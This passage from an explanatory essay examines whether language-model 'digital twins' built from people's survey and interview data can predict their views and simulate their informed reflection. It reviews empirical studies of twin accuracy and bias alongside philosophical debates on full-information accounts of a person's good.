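The first large tests were encouraging. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey for twins made from interviews. Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, reported an accuracy of 72% on questions they had held back, or 88% relative to people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, point out that the Twin-2K-500 test never compared the twins with simpler models given only a person's demographics. Both tests also used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data.

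Peng and colleagues therefore ran what they call a mega-study. Researchers from different fields designed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people are to share a particular article or how they feel about employers using algorithms to hire. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and the basic analysis in advance. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset took part in at least one study. Their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions.

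The mega-study also compared the twins with three baselines that the earlier test of them did not include: random answers, the generic model, and a model given only the 14 demographic facts.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Generic model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

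The full twin beats random answers by 0.119. The generic model beats them by 0.105, so about 88% of the twin's gain over chance requires no knowledge of the person. Demographics add 0.012, or about 10% of the gain. The hundreds of answers about personality, abilities and preferences add 0.002, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The twins do better on correlation. Adding personal answers raises it from 0.145 for the generic model to 0.197 for the twins, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. (The generic model's correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.) A correlation of 0.2 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

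The difference between the two measures is especially clear in people's ratings of how much they felt a lack of control. The full answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at predicting who felt less in control than others, without getting much closer to the ratings people gave. That improvement would be more useful for predicting whether Ana or Ben would be more open to a new fund than for predicting whether Ana would settle on 60 or 45.

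### Weak individuation and stereotyping

Peng and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to what they call insufficient individuation. They compare the generic model's answer to a first guess about a stranger that should change with facts about that person. In their twins, the facts change the guess too little. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between a twin and its own person was 0.252. The twin was closer to the generic model, at 0.175, and closer still to a model given only the person's demographics, at 0.132. So a twin of Ana would typically be closer to a stereotype of someone with her age, income and politics than to Ana, even though it had hundreds of her answers.

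Part of this gap is unavoidable. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next in ways that no twin could predict, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's. The full and demographic twins, by contrast, run on the same language model and share its tendencies. But unpredictable variation can't explain why the extra answers improved accuracy so little.

Weak individuation would make a simulation of reflection look more successful than it is. Ana's and Ben's twins might start at 65 and 45 instead of 80 and 30. If both simulations later reached 45, someone might credit the evidence with closing the whole 50-unit gap between Ana and Ben, when the copying had closed 30 units of it before either twin learned anything.

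The mega-study's twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the political centre. Correlations were lower on political questions, and on questions where some answers sound more respectable than others. A question about what the living owe to future people probably belongs to both groups. The study also found that twins were more rational than people and leaned towards certain opinions, so it is unclear how much of a twin's answer comes from the language model itself.

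### Why the headline figures differ

Much of the contrast between an 85% or 88% match and a correlation of 0.20 comes from the choice of measure. The mega-study's twins were 74.8% accurate, slightly better than the 72% that Toubia and colleagues had reported for the same kind of twin. Toubia's figures of 72% and 88% imply that people's own test-retest accuracy was about 82%. If people had been equally consistent in the mega-study, relative accuracy would have been about 91% for the full twins, 90% for the generic model and 77% for random answers.

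Correlations can differ just as much, because there are two kinds. Peng and colleagues calculate the correlation across people, one question at a time. In 2024, Park and colleagues calculated it across questions, one person at a time, which measures whether the twin gave high and low answers to the same questions as the person did. A twin can do well on this second kind with little information about the individual, if it gives high answers to the questions that tend to get high answers from everyone. Park and colleagues now report both kinds. For personality traits, their interview twins have a correlation of 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. For choices in economic games, where participants decided how much money to keep, share or invest, the correlations are 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people.

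The tests also differ in how closely their questions match the information the twin was given. Park's interviews and the General Social Survey both cover people's families, work, religion and politics. The researchers screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions. The interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The mega-study often asked people about situations that their earlier answers hadn't covered.

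These differences don't explain everything, because Park's richer twins do seem to be more like the people they simulate. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with the generic model. Twins made only from demographics agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time, much as in the mega-study. Twins made from both an interview and a survey agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They were also slightly closer to the person than to a demographic stereotype. Several of the researchers have since founded, or hold shares in, companies that develop such simulations. The interviews are not public, so outsiders can check only some of these results.

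Even here, much of the score can be achieved without knowing anything about the individual. Choosing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3% of the time, which achieves nearly two thirds of the best prompted twins' gain over random guessing. That share is well below the mega-study's 88%, though the two figures use different measures and different kinds of baseline.

Richer data didn't help with the economic games, which people played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given both an interview and a survey had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Someone simulating Ana's reflection may care more about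 the values she expresses than her choices under pressure, but a twin's accuracy on one doesn't guarantee its accuracy on the other.

### Newer models and the limits of the data

Park and colleagues first made their twins with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and have since remade them with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Twins with both an interview and a survey improved from 68.3% to 72.8% on the General Social Survey. Twins with only demographics improved almost as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. Having the interview and survey therefore added 12.1 percentage points with the old model and 12.4 with the new one. On these questions, the newer model was better at predicting people's views from their demographics, but hardly better at using the additional information about the individual.

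Peng and colleagues also tried other models on their data, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

The survey answers may be the main limit. Peng and colleagues tested this by training a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome on some participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and their actual responses to the new question. Even after training on 650 people, the correlation was below 0.29. So the 500 answers may contain little information about whether someone trusts a hiring algorithm, at least in a form that this method could use. The twins' correlation equalled that of a statistical model trained on about 180 people's responses, although the twins were given no responses to the new question.

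Training on other people's answers improves accuracy. Park's fine-tuned model matched people 75.2% of the time, up from 69.0% for the same model without fine-tuning. It reached only 62.2% when fine-tuned on demographics alone, so most of the benefit depended on the interviews and surveys. To do the same for reflection, a developer would need records of many people before and after they had thought a question through. No such records could exist for the centuries of thought that Christiano imagines.

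### Passing as someone in conversation

Another way to test a twin might be to see whether it convinces people who know the person. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could recognize how someone would reply. A model read a person's earlier posts or messages and had to pick their real reply from four options. Some of the test used characters from novels instead. GPT-5 was right 71.2% of the time overall. On a smaller set that human volunteers also attempted, it scored 60.0%, compared with 66.0% for the volunteers' majority vote. The models did best where the answer depended on word choice or consistent opinions, and worst where it depended on tone or on remembering something from the person's past.

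Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players. One is a person the judge knows, and the other is pretending to be that person. The researchers first ran the game with 30 students in groups of three acquaintances. The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result chance could explain.

The next experiment used the twin made from the lead author's messages, with 20 of his friends as players. In ten rounds, a judge chose between the twin and a friend who was imitating the author, and seven judges took the twin for the author. In another 20 rounds, a judge chose between the twin and the author himself, and 13 chose correctly. Coin flips would often produce results this uneven, so the experiment doesn't establish that the twin imitates the author better than his friends do, or that judges can tell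 it from him. The author also had to hold two of these conversations at once, which may have made him less recognizable.

Even a larger experiment of this kind would show little about whether the twin shared the author's values. The players discussed how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. The researchers chose these topics partly so that no player would have an advantage. In the games between students, the players relied mostly on vocabulary, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned values and preferences. The students who fooled a judge in the other 13 rounds did so by imitating an acquaintance, but that is no reason to think they had adopted the acquaintance's values.

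Failing the game doesn't show that a twin has the wrong values either. Some of the author's friends noticed that the twin used too many emojis or repeated a greeting, but it could have done both while agreeing with him about everything important. One complaint was more relevant to values. A friend who had called the twin incompetent found it suspicious that it didn't push back, as the real author would have. Wellyanto and colleagues think this may be partly because they had told the model to stay on topic. But a twin that gives way where the person would object is a poor starting point for simulating reflection, because it may accept an argument that the person would have rejected.

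## Telling the person's views from the model's own

A digital twin can also misrepresent someone by using knowledge the person lacks. Railton's Lonnie craves milk because he doesn't know he is dehydrated. His twin would run on a language model trained on information about dehydration, so it might ask for water right away. Lonnie would ask for water only after seeing the pharmacist, but the twin's builder wanted to know what he would say today.

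A person's data can show the model what the person thinks, but rarely what the person has never heard of, and the model can't easily set aside what it has learned. Digital twins are therefore somewhat idealized, even when nobody asked for that.

### Knowledge the person doesn't have

The mega-study by Peng and colleagues included a quiz about surcharges such as the "resort fee" that some hotels add to the bill. Each of 400 people saw six fees and picked a definition for each from four options. They were right 51.75% of the time, while their twins were right 99.88% of the time, even though the model had each person's answers to tests of cognitive ability and instructions to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

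The twins also did what experts would recommend more often than people did. One study gave people a few pieces of information about a problem and asked whether they would make a rough estimate, which the researchers considered the right approach. In that study, 59.4% of people said they would, compared with all but one of their 1,323 twins. In another study, 54% of Netflix users and 99.5% of their twins said they rated programmes to influence what Netflix would show them later.

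The evidence on biases is more mixed. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when something clearly worse than it is also offered. People showed this effect in new shopping scenarios, but their twins didn't. The twins also didn't show the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls in the middle of the range, and Peng and colleagues count this as excess rationality too. But the people as a group didn't show that effect either, so a faithful set of twins shouldn't have.

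Twins can be more biased than people in famous experiments. In a classic study of organ donation, more people chose to be donors when they had to opt out than when they had to opt in. When Peng and colleagues repeated it, the default had no reliable effect on people but a large effect on twins. With donation as the default, 61% of people and 88% of twins chose to be donors. In a less familiar scenario about green electricity, the default influenced people but had no reliable effect on twins. The researchers suspect that the model's training data covered the organ donation study better. If so, the twins reproduced what psychologists have written about people in general. A twin asked what Ana would conclude on reflection might similarly reproduce what writers say thoughtful people conclude.

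Researchers noticed that simulated people were too accurate well before anyone built twins from long interviews. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) calls this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". When the simulated participants estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, most gave exactly the right figure (660 degrees Celsius). Earlier GPT models didn't seem to do this, and the paper suggests that later training to make models more truthful may have caused it. That training is useful in an assistant, but it makes it harder to imitate people who don't know such facts.

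Better data about the person may not help. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which simulations distort the answers of a whole sample. Adding interviews and surveys to demographic facts roughly halved seven of them, including how much too little the answers varied. It didn't measurably reduce the eighth, which the researchers call hyper-rationality. In the economic games, the simulated choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. Fine-tuning reversed this distortion, so that the model contributed more to others than people do. Both tendencies matter for the question about the public fund, which also involves how much to give up for other people.

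### Opinions the person doesn't hold

Twins can also differ from people on questions with no clear right answer. In the mega-study, twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted. They were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone and more supportive of government regulation of surcharges. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. Peng and colleagues describe these leanings as "pro-human" and "pro-technology".

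In one study, people rated someone who donated to both American political parties. When the donor's stated reason was to find common ground, they rated the donor about the same as someone who gave to neither party. Their digital twins rated the donor clearly higher. Many readers will prefer the twins' attitude, even though the people they simulated didn't share it.

Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean on 92 questions related to political ideology. The twins built from the richest data were 0.01 standard deviations more conservative than the people they simulated, and twins built only from demographics were 0.03 standard deviations more liberal. Since even the demographic twins leaned so little, richer data can't be the main reason these results differ from the mega-study's. The newer model or the choice of questions may explain the difference. Trusting strangers and accepting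 hiring algorithms are not clearly left-wing or right-wing views, so a test of partisan lean could miss a lean on either one. A builder would have to check for a lean on the specific subject being simulated.

Ana doubts that long-term funds would ever reach anyone, so trust is part of the subject for her. A model that leans towards trust could weaken this doubt in her twin without providing any evidence about such funds. The twin would then give more to the future, and it would look as if the model had corrected a factual error.

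### Why random error would be easier to handle

If a twin's errors were random, the builder could average its answers over many runs, or at least see how widely they varied. But repeating the run doesn't remove an error that pushes every answer in the same direction. In the quiz about fees, more runs would have confirmed that the twins could give the definitions without showing what the people they simulated knew.

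Excess knowledge is a further problem when simulating reflection because it is easily mistaken for success. The builder wants an Ana who knows more and reasons better than the real one. If her twin gives a well-informed and careful answer, the builder is likely to credit the briefing, even though the underlying model would have answered that way without it. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" whose values come partly from the underlying model. They add that twins might be more promising as well-informed advisors than as copies.

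That suggestion makes sense for someone who wants good advice about hotel fees. But the twin still isn't an idealized advisor in the philosophers' sense, because some of the concerns it reflects may never have been Ana's.

Excess knowledge also spoils the comparison between before and after. To measure how a briefing would change Ana's view, the builder needs her answer before she reads it. If the model already contains most of the briefing's information, her twin may start at 65 instead of 80 and move only slightly when given the text. The builder might then conclude that Ana's view hardly depends on the facts, when the twin's first answer already reflected most of them.

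### Ana and Ben read the same briefing

Suppose the twins copy Ana and Ben accurately, so Ana's twin gives 80 units to the living and Ben's gives 30. Both twins then receive the same briefing on how long-term funds have performed. Ana's twin moves to 52 and Ben's to 49, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 units to 3. The generic model, given the same briefing, gives 50.

Perhaps the evidence shows that Ana was too pessimistic about long-term funds and Ben too optimistic, and the generic model gives the same answer because it was trained on that evidence. Or perhaps both answers are mostly the model's own, and the personal data adjusted them only slightly.

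The arithmetic fits both explanations. Suppose each twin's final answer is a weighted average:

final answer = *w* × (person's starting answer) + (1 − *w*) × (generic model's answer)

With *w* = 0.06, this gives 0.06 × 80 + 0.94 × 50 = 51.8 for Ana and 0.06 × 30 + 0.94 × 50 = 48.8 for Ben, which round to 52 and 49. Here *w* measures either how much an informed person's answer still depends on where they started, if the facts settle the question, or how much the model's answer depends on the personal data, if the model gave its own answer for both. Simulating a thousand more people would estimate *w* more precisely but wouldn't show which of these it measures.

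The size of the change is some reason for suspicion. Ana also thinks that people owe more to those whose needs they can see, and a briefing on fund performance doesn't address that belief. If the belief accounted for much of her 80, she should have stayed well above Ben. But she may never have known how much of the 80 it accounted for.

Twins may also react too strongly to what researchers show them. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on people and their twins and compared the effect sizes. Even for the twins with both interviews and surveys, the median effect was 4.9 times as large as in people. Part of the excess arises because twins' answers vary less than people's, which inflates their effect sizes. Dividing every change by five wouldn't correct for the overreaction, because twins sometimes react less than people do. When researchers in the mega-study asked people to consider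 the other side of an issue, their twins' attitudes changed less than their own.

Separating the two explanations requires data on people similar to Ana and Ben who really did become informed. If people who started near 80 ended near 53, and those who started near 30 ended near 48, the facts would explain most of the convergence. If the two groups ended at 70 and 40, a 30-point difference should have remained, and the simulation removed 27 points of it. Even good data would describe groups, and Ana could still be an exception in hers.

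### Testing what the answer depends on

A builder can use the tests below to find out whether a twin's conclusion depends on the person, the briefing or the underlying model. They require no data on informed people and no new data from Ana.

The easiest check is to run the generic model with and without the briefing. If its answer is 50 both times, the briefing did not change it, and the twins may have moved towards a view the model already had. The builder can also give the twins an unrelated text of the same length. If Ana's twin falls from 80 to 52 after reading about bridge maintenance, the evidence about funds did not cause the drop. If the twins do respond to the evidence, a briefing that reports the opposite findings should move them in the opposite direction.

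However, agreement with the generic model doesn't prove that a twin is wrong. If Ana were asked to add 17 and 25, she, her twin and the generic model should all answer 42. Park and colleagues could also compare their twins' answers with those of the real people, but the builder doesn't know what Ana would answer after reading the briefing.

The builder can also swap the personal data. Replacing all of Ana's data with Ben's produces Ben's twin, and the answers of 52 and 49 already show how little difference that makes after the briefing. Swapping only part of the data reveals more. The builder could keep Ana's age, income and politics but replace her interview with one from someone else who shares them. If the answer stays the same, the model is relying on the demographic facts rather than the interview. Or the builder could change only the passage in which Ana explains what she owes to people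 whose needs she can see, much as *The Value Sensitivity Gap* changes one sentence about a patient's values.

Peng and colleagues made a related comparison with short pieces of writing. They asked people and their twins to describe, for instance, a time when they felt grateful for someone's help. Each person's text was only slightly more similar to their own twin's than to a randomly chosen twin's.

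A twin can pass a swap test and still be inaccurate, because details about the person may affect its answers more than they affect the person's own. In the study of surcharges, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, and this relationship was more than twice as strong among the twins. Changing Ana's politics in the data given to her twin would probably change its answer, perhaps by much more than it should.

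Changing the underlying model is another useful test. Suppose a second model, given the same briefing and no personal data, says 65. The twins built on it might then come out in several ways:

- At 66 for Ana and 64 for Ben, the twins follow the model, and the earlier answers near 50 said little about either person.
- At 52 and 49, the conclusion doesn't depend on what the second model says by default, which makes it more plausible that the briefing and the personal data produced it.
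- At 74 and 38, much of the original difference survives, so the first model was probably suppressing it.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Models are trained on much of the same text and then given similar further training, so two of them may share a bias and agree for reasons that have nothing to do with Ana.

### Getting a model to leave out what it knows

It would be better to prevent the problem by restricting each twin to what its person knows. Several 2026 studies tried to make models simulate ignorance, with uneven results.

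Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models playing video-game-style characters. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. The model can read Spanish but has to answer as someone who can't. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place. If the reply changes to match, the model is using information the character couldn't understand. If the reply mentions the object and place from the other version, the model is guessing.

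The 11 smaller open-weight models used speech that the character couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech that the character couldn't hear 72 points more often. But when Zhang asked separately, most of them correctly stated what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the mistake, so current models can avoid using information the character lacks in this setting. Their success sometimes depended on details of the prompt, though. Changing the layout, the character description and other features together raised the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

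One remedy that worked was giving the model only what the character could observe. For Ana's twin, this means leaving out of the prompt anything Ana hasn't seen, including the briefing, until the builder wants to test the briefing's effect. But the builder can't leave out what the model learned in training, which is where the definitions of hotel fees came from.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore knowledge from training. Models were asked to play people who knew little about a subject and to rate obscure but real things, such as the supplement psyllium husk, from 1 to 7. For each real item, the researchers invented one that had a similar name but that the models didn't recognize, such as "Psyllyer humb". They told the models that the person had never heard of the item.

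When asked directly, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item, but they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on average than invented ones. All five models showed a difference in this direction. Lee and colleagues had no human participants for comparison, and people who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more real. But that can't easily explain why real household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts. The model's knowledge of the hazards probably affected those ratings. So if Ana's twin denies having read about long-term funds, the builder shouldn't rely on that denial.

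Another option is to use a different kind of model. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour, but these were less accurate overall than twins built on GPT-4.1. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) finds more promise in pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants. They can reproduce many typical human mistakes, although usually less often than people make them.

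The same paper proposes adding a supervisor model. When the simulation uses a fact, the supervisor estimates the probability that someone with the person's background would know it, and accepts the answer with that probability. If half of all people like Ana know what a resort fee is, her twin would get that question right about half the time. The paper describes this as work in progress and reports no results. Even perfect estimates would only make the twins' average score realistic. They wouldn't show whether Ana herself knows what a resort fee is, which the builder could find out by giving her the quiz.

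## Adding knowledge the person lacks

The builder can use a quiz to measure what Ana knows about hotel fees. To estimate what she would think about the public fund if she knew more, which no quiz can measure, the builder has to deliberately give her twin information. Learning a single fact can leave what Ana cares about unchanged, but learning what another kind of life is like may change it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could know this about every life open to them and still judge as the same person.

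### One missing fact

The person about to drink the bleach lacks only one fact. In the comment beneath the LessWrong article, the reader explains how a machine could supply it. The machine would build a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions and then, if possible, separate the person's beliefs about the world from what they ultimately value. It would replace those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and run the model again.

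Some invented numbers show why the new decision is still the person's. Suppose they value drinking water at 10, drinking bleach at −1,000 and leaving the glass alone at 0, and are 99.9% sure that the glass contains water. The expected value of drinking is:

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99

The expected value of drinking is more than 0, so they drink. If the machine raises the probability of bleach to 100%, the expected value falls to −1,000 and they leave the glass alone. The three values, which represent everything the person cares about in this example, haven't changed.

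Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, starts from cases in which learning a fact changes what someone wants. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire after learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In a less simple case, a philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard becomes less keen after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Pay is presumably only one of the things this person cares about, so the effect of the new fact depends on how much pay matters to them compared with, say, working outdoors. Predicting the philosopher's choice therefore takes a much better model of the person than predicting that they don't want to drink poison, which almost any model would do.

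Ana's doubt about long-term funds is like the case of the lifeguard's pay. Correcting the doubt gives her no new aim, but to predict how far her 80 should fall, her twin must capture how much the doubt mattered to her. Sobel describes a theory by the philosopher Donald Hubin that relies on such cases. Hubin holds that people learn from information how to get what they already want for its own sake, and that a person's good depends only on those existing wants. When someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake.

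The comment's author expects beliefs to be difficult to separate from values, because an accurate model of human decisions "would be a highly messy structure". They are no easier to separate in a digital twin, because the builder can't directly replace Ana's belief about funds. The builder can only add text to the prompt and test whether anything else changed.

### Lives that a description can't convey

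Telling someone what is in a glass takes one sentence, but full-information accounts require the person to know everything relevant about every life they might lead. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives examples of how hard that would be. A person might have to choose between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. They would become a different person in each, with different loves and hates, and would come to value some of what they had chosen.

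Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that nobody could be in a position to compare such lives properly. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some lives can't be evaluated from a description. The person judging them has to experience them.
2. Experiencing one life can leave someone unable to experience another without bias.
3. An advisor who lived the lives one after another, remembering each, would therefore not experience the later ones as the actual person would. Sobel's example is a first kiss. There are many first kisses a person might have, but after a few of them the advisor can't have another as someone who has never kissed anyone.
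4. The advisor could instead forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all the memories at the end.
5. But the advisor would then judge every life with the memories of all the others. Suddenly remembering a life from that perspective may be very unlike living it, so the advisor could still misjudge it.

In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion, gwern outlines the argument and calls the two versions "serial" and "amnesia". Sobel also objects that the amnesia version might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane might leave no suitable advisor, crazy88 and a co-author point out, because anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for them might go insane.

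Sobel has two further objections that don't depend on how the advisor gains experience. One is that there are too many voices. A fully informed person's outlook would still change over time, so each person has many informed versions, which may disagree. Choosing the version from one particular moment seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to compare how much each cares, which is also a problem when comparing different people's well-being.

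Sobel's other worry is that an advisor used to a perfect existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, because it would measure the person's life against its own. People might think the same about their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage, because they would compare those lives with what they had lost. Sobel isn't claiming that death can never be good for anyone. Murphy (1999) quotes his more general diagnosis, that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

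The amnesia version is easy to set up in software. A builder can run a separate copy of Ana's twin for each life, so that nothing carries over from one life to another. Someone must still compare the results, and a further copy that reads the others' reports has only descriptions. If the first step of Sobel's argument is right, descriptions aren't enough. The reports themselves are also based on descriptions, because a twin that "lives" a religious life is drawing on what people have written about religious lives.

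### Rosati's chameleon

Rosati argues that the idea of an advisor who fully understood all of a person's possible lives is incoherent. Norlin explains this argument with two examples. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means deciding whether to develop or suppress certain sensibilities.

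A normal person would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who appreciated both would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes this argument and Sobel's as the claim that the advisor has to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. He thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's view in its usual form.

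Norlin isn't convinced that Rosati has shown such an advisor to be impossible, rather than just very hard to imagine. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also defends full-information accounts against Rosati. According to gwern, Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let the informed self appreciate different viewpoints. That reply works only if remembering a life is enough like living it, which Sobel doubts. Gwern also describes a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who thinks an advisor could judge a life from facts about it without taking up its viewpoint. If Tupa is right, Sobel's argument fails at its first step. But many parents would probably say that no list of facts could have told them what having a child would be like.

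Whoever is right, a builder can learn from Rosati that some knowledge requires new traits. In Norlin's summary, someone who freely points out their friends' faults can't grasp how uncomfortable this makes the friends without feeling some of that discomfort on their behalf. If the person lacks empathy, a builder who gives the simulation this knowledge also has to give it empathy, even if the plan was to add only facts.

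Like Rosati's chameleon, a language model can describe a life of prayer as a believer might, and then a life without it as an atheist might. The chameleon had no personality from which to choose between such lives, but a model asked which life Ana would prefer will usually pick one. The model's own leanings may determine its choice if Ana's data don't.

### Whether an estimate needs a perfect judge

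An estimate of what someone values can be wrong in places and still be useful, unlike a definition of a person's good. Crazy88 and a co-author use this difference to answer most of Sobel's objections. Their example is a parliament of simulated versions of one person.

The parliament's members reach one decision by voting and trading. None of them has to live several lives and forget them, so neither objection to the amnesia version applies. The two writers admit that because no member has experienced every life, each may overrate or underrate some part of their own. They think this problem might rule out the parliament as a definition of a person's good, but that it could still provide an estimate if the members together know enough.

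Using a parliament to handle too many voices partly moves the problem to the choice of members. Suppose versions of Ana in her thirties would give the living 70 units and versions in their seventies would give 50. By simple majority, a parliament with three younger members and two older ones would choose 70, while one with two younger members and three older ones would choose 50. Trading might lead to a compromise, but the builder would still have influenced it by choosing the members. Crazy88 and the co-author give a more extreme example, in which most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, so choosing members at random could result in "a vote by the mad".

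Gwern replies more generally that Sobel's argument assumes the judge must never err. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, states that no program can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program does. If lives and the people judging them were programs, any judge would face some lives it couldn't assess. People following quite different moral theories would have the same problem, so gwern concludes that the argument proves too much. If the judge may err, an advisor with incomplete knowledge becomes acceptable.

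Others have suggested lower standards too. Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, as gwern describes it, compares lives two at a time and uses a point system to deal with ties and inconsistent rankings. Murphy says, in a passage gwern quotes, that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin suggests requiring only that the person know everything they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this.

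These replies answer the first-kiss example, since no builder needs a complete ranking of first kisses, but they don't correct errors that all the simulated versions share. If every member of Ana's parliament has read about religious lives and none has lived one, they may all underrate the same things, and a vote won't correct that. Sobel's first step therefore remains a serious difficulty when the question is what sort of life to lead. It matters less for the public fund, where much of what Ana lacks is ordinary information about how such funds have performed.

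The objection that the person might be better off dead also survives in part. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* concedes that it plausibly still applies to the parliament. A comment on the article suggests giving the extrapolated version an accurate model of the original person. That version could then predict which improvements the person would find joyful, and would have no reason to treat the person's present state as a loss compared with its own.

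This would probably prevent the mistake Sobel describes, but it wouldn't by itself prevent milder ones. An improved Ana could consider the actual Ana's enjoyment of an evening of television worthless, even after correctly predicting it.

### What an informed self could justify

Shemmer raises a different problem, which would remain even if a fully informed self were possible. He asks what such a self could reasonably want the actual person to want. In his example, a man is about to drink what he thinks is a glass of gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which he dislikes.

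If the informed self simply wanted the man to stop wanting the drink, it would be wishing for a change of mind that made no sense to him. If it imagined him with all its information, he would become the informed self, and what is good for the informed self may not be what is good for the man. Shemmer therefore proposes that the informed self should want only what the man could rationally accept if he learned that his informed self wanted it. The man need not understand the justification, as long as someone he reasonably trusts could.

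A glass of petrol that the man takes for gin passes this test. Evidence could convince him that it is petrol, and he already wants to stay alive. Now suppose that he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and that his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks the informed self can't justify wanting him to want vanilla. He gives three limits on advice that comes from experience:

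- The experience may have caused the informed self's preference, but it gives the man a reason only if it shows him how to get something he already wants or should want.
- Nobody can check that the informed self's delight feels like any delight the man has had.
- The informed self's preferences keep changing, because every further moment of life brings new experience, so advice that depended on them would keep changing too.

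Shemmer admits that the results clash with common sense. A man in the mood for an action film goes to a good Bond film and has a terrible time, because watching it makes him want something subtler. Most people would say he should have seen a drama. On Shemmer's reading of Railton, though, the drama wasn't better for him, because no information he could have had beforehand would have justified changing his mind.

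In another case, a man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, now respects gay people, and wants the actual man to respect them too. The actual man could only conclude that his informed self had lost his mind. Shemmer says we must give up either this kind of theory or our intuitions about such cases. If we keep the theory, what is good for people depends on their current desires and on those they could come to have for good reasons, given their stable aims and information that is public, at least in principle.

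Sobel takes almost the opposite view of ice cream. If someone would love butter pecan on trying it, Sobel thinks the flavour is already connected to them, and that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is giving them a good reason. So the disagreement is partly about whether a taste that someone would acquire already gives them a reason to satisfy it.

Someone building a simulation can avoid much of this dispute. Shemmer can't say that the man wants vanilla because he wants pleasure, since Shemmer's theory is supposed to explain well-being without assuming an account of pleasure. The builder is making a prediction, so they can assume that people usually want to enjoy their ice cream, and could ask people with similar tastes whether they liked vanilla.

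But Shemmer's limits are still useful for checking a simulation's answers. For each change in the twin's view, the builder can ask which of Ana's existing aims it serves and which publicly available fact explains it. A lower share for the living passes this test if records show that long-term funds last and Ana already wanted to help future people if she could. A new fondness for distant generations fails if there is no such fact, because better information isn't enough to explain the change. It may still be an improvement, as most readers will think the change was for the man on the island.

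### How the briefing affects the conclusion

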